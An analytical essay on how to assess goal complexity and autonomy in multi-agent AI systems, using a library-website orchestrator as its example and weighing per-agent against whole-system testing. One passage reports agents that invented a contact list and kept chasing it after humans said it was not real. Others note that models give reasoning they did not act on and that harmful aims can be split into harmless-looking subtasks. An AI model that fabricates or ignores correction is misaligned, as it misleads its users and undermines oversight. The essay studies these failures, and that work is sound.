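An assessor can test whether a system has a goal, and where in the system it is, by changing something and seeing whether the goal predicts what happens next. The causal account suggests changing the goal itself and changing the means available. Shapiro's work suggests changing who is in charge. He points out that an office like the presidency outlasts each president because people have accepted a plan that specifies whom to obey. If the library's goal is held in a similar way, it should persist when the orchestrator is replaced.

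An assessor can test whether the top-level goal shapes the division of work by replacing "older readers" with "blind readers" in the request. If the request guides the system, the orchestrator should drop the contrast check and send out briefs about image descriptions and form labels. The assessor should write down this prediction first, because almost any difference in the briefs could be matched to some goal afterwards. The assessor can also reword the request without changing its meaning, for example to "elderly visitors". If the briefs change just as much, the system is reacting to the wording rather than the goal.

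**Does the system find another route when a worker fails?** Suppose the website blocks the tool that measures contrast. An orchestrator whose goal is readable pages could have a worker take the colors from the site's design files, or ask the staff for them. Sending out the same brief again would be weak evidence of that goal, since a simple program can do that. The test should use a failure that the designers didn't prepare for. A system can also fail this test because of poor communication, as when Stojanovska and colleagues' workers didn't report that a website had refused access. In that case the orchestrator may have had the goal but no information showing that it needed another route.

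**Does the goal persist if the orchestrator is replaced?** The assessor could replace the orchestrator halfway through the job with a new one that lacks the old one's context. If the new orchestrator reads a file containing the request and the plan, it can carry on. If it finds only contrast measurements and half-rewritten pages, it may conclude that the project is for people with poor eyesight and overlook online booking. That would show that the goal existed only in the old orchestrator's context.

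The contractor's script, which runs the same steps for every library, gives quite different results.

| Test | Orchestrator and workers | The contractor's script |
|---|---|---|
| Change the request | Probably sends out different briefs | Runs the same steps |
| Make a worker fail | Can find another route if it learns of the failure | Stops, or uses a backup the contractor wrote |
| Replace the orchestrator | Carries on if the request and plan are saved | Has no orchestrator, and runs the same way on another computer |

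The script seems to pass the last test, but its steps continue only because none of them depends on the request. Persistence is evidence of a goal only in a system that also responds when the goal or the available means change.

Such a script has no top-level goal of its own. The contractor had one when writing it, and the librarian has one when she runs it. If we include the contractor in the system, the result changes, because a contractor who hears about blind readers can rewrite the steps. The same goes for a script that a model writes for a particular job. The model may respond to the request while writing the script, but the steps are fixed once the script is running. An assessor therefore has to decide who and what is part of the system, and over what period, before running any of the tests.

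Replacing the orchestrator in the library's system would distinguish between two of the four answers. If the work loses its direction, the goal was the orchestrator's, but if a new orchestrator can pick up the work from the shared files, it makes more sense to say that the system has the goal. Carlini's compiler team is a clearer example of a system having the goal, since any one of the 16 agents could have stopped and the others would still have had the code, the task files and the test of whether the compiler could build Linux. Scoring each agent separately may miss a goal held in this way.

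None of the three tests shows that the system's goal is the one the librarian had in mind. An orchestrator that took "easier" to mean "fewer features" could change its briefs sensibly, work around every failure and leave clear notes for its successor while removing features she wanted to keep.

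## Does scoring each agent separately understate the goal?

In the library's system, no worker's brief mentions the trade-off between older readers and the local historian. This suggests a general argument against per-member assessment:

1. The assessor scores each agent by the goal in its brief.
2. Every brief is simpler and more definite than the top-level goal.
3. The top-level goal belongs to the system.
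4. No single member has a goal as complex as the top-level goal.

If all four statements are true, no member's score shows how complex the system's goal is. Adding the scores wouldn't help, because GC levels are ranks, and four GC.1 goals aren't equivalent to one GC.4 goal.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it alone. The million-move puzzle shows that "has a goal no higher than GC.1" is not compositional, so an assessor can't rely on member scores to establish it for the system. Each agent only had to make one move (GC.1), while the system pursued a single goal through a very long series of moves (GC.2).

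One counterexample is enough to show that scoring each agent separately can understate a goal. It would do so systematically only if the four statements held for most systems, and each fails for some common designs.

### Scoring the brief or the model

An assessor may score agents by their abilities instead of their briefs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use both methods. They score AlphaGo by the one goal it pursues, but they score ChatGPT-3.5 by its ability to respond sensibly to a range of complicated requests. If an assessor scored the library's contrast checker by ability, and the checker ran on a GC.4 model, it would get GC.4 for comparing twenty pages with a threshold. If the whole system did nothing but check contrast, that score would overstate the system's goal by three levels.

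Under the ability reading, a scorer must also decide what counts as part of the agent, because memory and access to outside knowledge can raise its score. A contrast checker that can only open pages and read color values can't redesign a website, even if its model could do so with other tools. The model might score GC.4, while the checker with its current tools scores only GC.2. The lower score describes the checker today, but the higher one is relevant to a developer who is thinking of giving it a file editor.

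Ability scores can also be too low. Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers underestimate AI systems when they study models in isolation, because interacting agents can do things that none of them can do alone. Their paper mostly draws analogies with psychology and neuroscience, but the puzzle experiment is a direct example, since the agents needed voting to get every move right.

### Briefs that are as complex as the request

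Whether a brief is simpler than the request depends partly on the measure. The library's request has nine words, and the brief for the rewriting worker has 22. A full account of what would make the website easier for older readers would be much longer than either, but nobody has written it. An assessor who counts stated constraints could easily rate the brief as more complex, because it names three pages and a reading level.

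A brief can also be exact but demanding, like the year's staff schedule, or as broad as "Build the search feature".

In some systems the brief contains the whole request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, draws on accounts from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. It describes some customer-facing systems in which one agent sends each query to a specialist along with the entire original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist then has the same goal as the system, so scoring it by that goal gives the right answer.

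Reid and colleagues also found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents deliberately, except in programming tools, where orchestrators send out workers. Their evidence comes from conversations with selected firms, so it can't be used to estimate what share of systems work this way. But it suggests that not every business using several agents arranges them as the library does, with a broad request at the top and bare instructions below.

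### When a person has divided the work

The contractor's script has no top-level goal of its own, so low scores for its steps may be accurate.

One reply is that a goal can belong to a person even when software does most of the interpreting. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, and a human owns the goal at all of them. The levels differ in where the agent takes over the main responsibility. At the lowest level, it only carries out tasks. At the second it also forms the tasks, at the third it divides the goal, and at the top two it interprets the goal.

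The argument therefore doesn't need to claim that the system owns the top-level goal, only that the system interprets the goal and works toward it. This is true of the library's orchestrator but not of the contractor's script. An assessor can score the script's steps and correctly report a simple system, unless the report is also supposed to cover the contractor's decisions.

### The orchestrator is a member too

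The most serious objection is that one member may have a goal as complex as the whole system's. If the assessor scores the library's orchestrator by the full request, scoring each agent separately no longer understates the system's goal.

This objection works well for a system with one orchestrator and a short request, but less well when orchestrators are nested. Suppose the library's top orchestrator sends one agent the brief "Improve the catalogue" and another "Improve room booking". The first agent finds that the historian's search conflicts with a simpler front page, and resolves the conflict without reporting it. The top orchestrator still holds the request, but it receives no information about one of the hardest trade-offs the system made.

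Miehling and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one agent divides a task and sets a goal for a second agent. They argue that each agent on its own only chooses how to reach a goal it was given, but that the pair has also chosen a goal. An assessor could object that the first agent chose the second agent's goal, so a careful score for the first agent would count that choice. This kind of scoring becomes harder in a longer chain, because each agent sets only the next agent's goal. Miehling and colleagues add that the user's request constrains these intermediate goals less and less as the chain grows.

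Sometimes no agent sees the whole request. Suppose the librarian attaches a 900-page accessibility plan, which is too long for one agent's context. The orchestrator has several workers each read a chapter and send back a summary. One chapter requires the catalogue search to be one click away, and another allows only five links on the front page. If either summary omits its rule, no agent has both rules, even though the librarian gave both to the system.

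Agents that work from a shared board may also each hold only part of the goal. But any of them could read the entire board and have the full goal in its context for a while, so its score would depend on when the assessor scored it.

Agents with a shared store can even take on a goal that nobody assigned. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named after the list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Finding a list is a much simpler goal than organizing an event, so an assessor who scored the agents by what they were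 doing that week would have understated the complexity of the group's assigned goal.

### Scoring the library's system

The table applies the GC levels to the library. The scores are illustrative and assume that all the agents run on the same model with similar tools and memory, and that the orchestrator's score is based on the request it received.

| What the assessor scores | Assigned-goal reading | Ability reading |
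|---|---|---|
| Worker that lists the busiest pages | GC.1 | GC.4 |
| Worker that checks contrast | GC.1 | GC.4 |
| Worker that rewrites three pages | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Worker that runs the tests | GC.1 | GC.4 |
| **Highest score without the orchestrator** | **GC.2** | **GC.4** |
| Orchestrator | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| **Highest score with the orchestrator** | **GC.4** | **GC.4** |
| **Whole system** | **GC.4** | **GC.4** |

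The rewriting worker gets GC.2 because it has a single aim but needs several steps to simplify each page without losing facts. The whole system gets GC.4 because it has to balance the needs of older readers against those of the historian. GC.4 doesn't account for the need to interpret "easier", which is better recorded separately as openness. If the level is read as a measure of ability, GC.4 may be too low for a current model with tools, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave that level to one from 2024.

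Member scores understate the system's goal in only one of the four combinations, when the assessor uses the assigned-goal reading and leaves out the orchestrator. The gap is then two levels. Another assessor might count each page as a subgoal and put the rewriting worker at GC.3, which would reduce the gap to one level.

The orchestrator's score is also open to dispute, because it depends on whether the assessor scores the request or the plan, and the assessor has to say which. If the orchestrator took "easier" to mean better contrast and plainer words, and did not account for the historian, its plan would have a few subgoals and no trade-offs, and an assessor who scored the plan would give it GC.3. The conflict between readers would still be part of what the librarian asked for, so member scores would understate the goal by one level even with the orchestrator included.

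### Five designs

Other designs give different results. The next table compares the highest score among the members with the score of the whole system.

| Design | Assigned-goal reading | Ability reading |
|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator that receives the full request | Matches, but understates if the assessor scores only the workers | Usually matches if the request is demanding, and overstates if it is simple |
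| Pipeline written by a person | Roughly matches the software alone, but understates the goal of the software and its author together | Overstates the software's goal if strong models carry out the steps |
| Nested orchestrators | Matches if the top orchestrator knows about the main trade-offs, and understates if they come up lower down and stay there | Usually matches if the request is demanding |
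| Peers with a shared task list | Understates if each agent has only the task it claimed, and matches if each also has the overall goal | Can understate if the group manages something no member could do alone |
| Strong models in narrow roles, with a simple overall goal | Matches, or understates slightly if the job is long | Overstates, often by several levels |

It is therefore too strong to say that scoring each agent separately "systematically" understates the goal. If the score measures how complex a goal each agent is able to pursue, it probably overstates the goal more often than it understates it, since developers often put capable models in small roles. If the score measures the goal each agent was assigned, most errors are understatements, but there may be no error if the assessor includes an agent that received the whole request.

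Scoring agents separately will regularly give scores that are too low when a system interprets a broad request itself and the assessor scores only agents that received small parts of it, judging each by its brief. This can easily happen even when the assessor is careful. Reid and colleagues report that specialist companies now supply agents as a service. A company that sold a contrast checker to libraries could test it thoroughly and still know nothing about the orchestrators that its customers connect it to.

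Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework doesn't specify which unit to score, and one of the definitions they build on allows an agent to consist of several agents. They score the Waymo car as a single unit, though its obstacle detector would presumably have scored lower on its own. They also mention in a footnote on systems theory that complex goals often have properties that nobody could predict from the individual subgoals. Both points favor scoring the whole system when its parts work toward one request.

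### Testing subtasks and testing the whole

Developers face a similar choice when they test whether a system works. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing an agent's reliability on each subtask separately, because small error rates add up over a long job. One early developer of a GPT-4 agent for troubleshooting Amazon's cloud service divided the agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote separate tests for each. Where a full list of subtasks would be too long, Shavit and colleagues suggest starting with risky actions, such as financial transactions.

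Shavit and colleagues also warn that an agent may do every subtask reliably and still fail to chain them together. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A worker agent that booked the ticket could have passed every ticket-booking test. They conclude that there are few better options than testing the agent from end to end, in conditions as close as possible to real use.

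Work since 2023 mostly agrees. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents together, set up as a company will use them, over many rounds of interaction, since some failures take time to develop. They also suggest deliberately causing faults, such as by making a worker unavailable or corrupting its report, to see whether the system recovers. In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) describe a "decomposition mismatch". Traditional testing assumes that evidence about components, plus some tests of how they connect, supports claims about the whole system, but agent systems often fail because of how planners, memory, tools and users interact. The review's counts show what researchers have studied, not how often component tests mislead people, and the review still considers component tests necessary.

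Those tests are worth keeping because they can help developers locate a fault. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for programming agents, one end-to-end run can take hours and show only that something failed. The developer doesn't know whether to fix the context, the tools, the checking or the way the system split the task. The paper recommends testing each component alone and in combination with the others.

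*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate the contributions of individual agents. It describes eight agents that work in sequence to help people write better prompts. Each agent uses the previous one's output, so the researchers couldn't trace any result for users to a particular agent. Their logs gave some evidence about three of the eight. For example, the agent that judges prompts gave the system's own first attempts an average of 3.97 out of 10, so it wasn't approving everything it received. The researchers still limit their claims to the pipeline as a whole.

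The Chinese company Meituan combines the two approaches. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025) describes its customer-service system, in which a lead agent divides tasks among other agents. Meituan's engineers check both whether the system solves the customer's problem and whether it does what they expect at key points along the way.

For the library, whoever writes either kind of test would have to go back to the request and ask who else uses the website. Tests based on the four briefs wouldn't cover the advanced search, and neither would an end-to-end test that only checks that the site loads and the text is readable.

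### Scoring autonomy task by task

Trumpler and colleagues avoid choosing between agents and systems at the start. They score autonomy, not goal complexity, and their basic unit is the task. They record who created each task and whether the system consulted anyone about it, and they can then combine the records for one agent, a team or a whole system. Their score is

$$AS = w_1 \frac{N_I}{N} + w_2\left(1 - \frac{N_C}{N}\right),$$

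where $N$ is the number of tasks, $N_I$ the number that the system created itself and $N_C$ the number on which it consulted someone. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1.

Suppose the librarian's request counts as one task, the orchestrator creates four more, and it consults her about one of the five. With equal weights, the system scores $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The contrast checker's only task came from the orchestrator, and it consulted nobody, so on its own it scores $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. The other three workers get the same score. The contrast check counts as self-created when the assessor scores the whole system, but as assigned from outside when the assessor scores only the worker.

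Recording tasks first helps because the assessor can calculate both scores from the same log. But the method doesn't measure how complex the goal is, so four trivial tasks would give the library's system the same 0.8 as four very hard ones. It also doesn't count collaboration, such as two agents settling a question together without either consulting or instructing the other.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep their costs down. Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the factory and wholesaler were too noisy to show a clear trend. We can therefore tell little from an agent's score about how well it will do unless we also know its place in the system. The simulated user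 approved every request for consultation, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a person refuses.

### Following the goal from request to result

A whole-system assessment of the library's website would start with the librarian's original request, before the orchestrator changed it. The assessor would save the request with any standing instructions and list the points the request leaves open, ideally before looking at the finished site, since an answer can look obvious once somebody has built it. Starting with the request also matters for safety, because someone can divide a harmful aim into parts that each look harmless.

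The assessor would then follow each open point through the briefs, reports and final assembly, and record who settled it and on what basis. Reid and colleagues recommend that systems log both what each agent received and what it inferred. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent, either as ordinary text or as a form with fixed fields.

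| Point | Request passed on as text | Request passed on as a form |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and number of nights | Stated by the contractor | Stated by the contractor |
| Departure airport | The booking agent assumed the head office's airport, which was wrong | The field was empty, so the agent asked |
| Class of fare | The booking agent assumed an executive and chose business class | The field was empty, so the agent asked |

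The goal is equally complex in both versions, and so is the booking agent's task. No complexity score would distinguish the two versions, but a record of who settled each point would. A similar record for the library could show who settled the website's seven bits of openness.

Such a record needs an entry for points that no single agent settled. Reid and colleagues note that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Suppose one worker ranks pages by visits, another shortens the menu, and the orchestrator keeps only links to highly ranked pages. The advanced search disappears, though no agent decided to remove it. Blaming the last agent to edit the menu would be misleading.

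The assessor also has to be careful with the reasons agents give for their decisions. Shavit and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its decision, and that asking for an explanation afterwards will probably produce an invented one. Comparing the request with the brief is safer. If "older readers" in the request becomes "readers with poor eyesight" in the brief, the orchestrator has narrowed the goal, whatever reason it gives.

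At the end, the assessor would compare the website with the original request and add any open points found during the work. The assessor would then score complexity from the request and these points, state the measure used, and report the score with a record of who settled each point.

### What a whole-system assessment costs

Following one job in this way might take a person a day, but finding out how a system usually behaves takes far longer. Reid and colleagues explain that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so testers have to test each situation more than once.

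If each of the library's five agents can behave in two ways that matter, there are 32 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 640 runs. At two hours per run, one after another, that is 53 days. With ten agents there are 1,024 combinations, and the same plan would take more than four and a half years. Testing this way is impractical for a library website, so testers simplify the simulation. Reid and colleagues warn that this leaves a wide gap between what is tested and what happens in use.

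The library could save effort by combining methods. It could run component tests on every change, since these are quick and show what to fix, and follow a few whole jobs from request to result, choosing those in which a wrong interpretation would do serious harm or be hard to notice. For an agent that only reports contrast failures for a person to read, a whole-system assessment probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

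### Where the system ends

The assessor also has to decide what belongs to the system. The five agents clearly do, but the librarian, the contractor, the project files and the company that trained the model can settle open points too. Miehling and colleagues describe an agentic system as a collection of agents that interact with people and an environment, which includes everything outside the system. On this view, another company's agent is part of the environment.

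Such a line can move while the system is running. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it controls every agent in its system when a customer is using an agent to deal with the company. If the library's booking page starts receiving requests from readers' own AI assistants, a change that makes the page easier for people to use may make it harder for those assistants. An assessor who tested only the library's agents would miss this. The agents inside a system and the links among them can also change.

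Official definitions don't settle whether to assess agents separately or together. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI law, reports that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Supervisor both define agentic AI as several agents coordinated by an orchestrator. That definition makes it natural to assess the agents together. The paper calls the definition a mistake, because an AI system's power to cause harm depends on its tools and on whether it can keep acting in a loop, not on how many models it contains. That is a good reason not to exempt single agents. But several agents with one goal may still need to be assessed together, and the number of agents still affects who interprets the goal.

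Limiting a test's scope for practical reasons can also exclude what matters most. Meituan's engineers leave the user interface out of their end-to-end tests, which is sensible for checking whether an agent solved a customer's problem. But if the goal is to make a website easier for older readers, the interface is the result being assessed, so a test that left it out would be useless.

A workable boundary runs from where the request enters to where the result reaches its users, and includes everything in between that can settle an open point. The record would still list people and companies outside the boundary if their earlier choices settled such a point. When the choice of boundary changes the score a lot, the assessor could also report scores for two boundaries. For example, the contractor's script might score GC.2 by itself and GC.4 with the contractor included. A library deciding how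 closely to watch the software needs the lower score, while one that wants to know who decided what "easier" means has to include the contractor.
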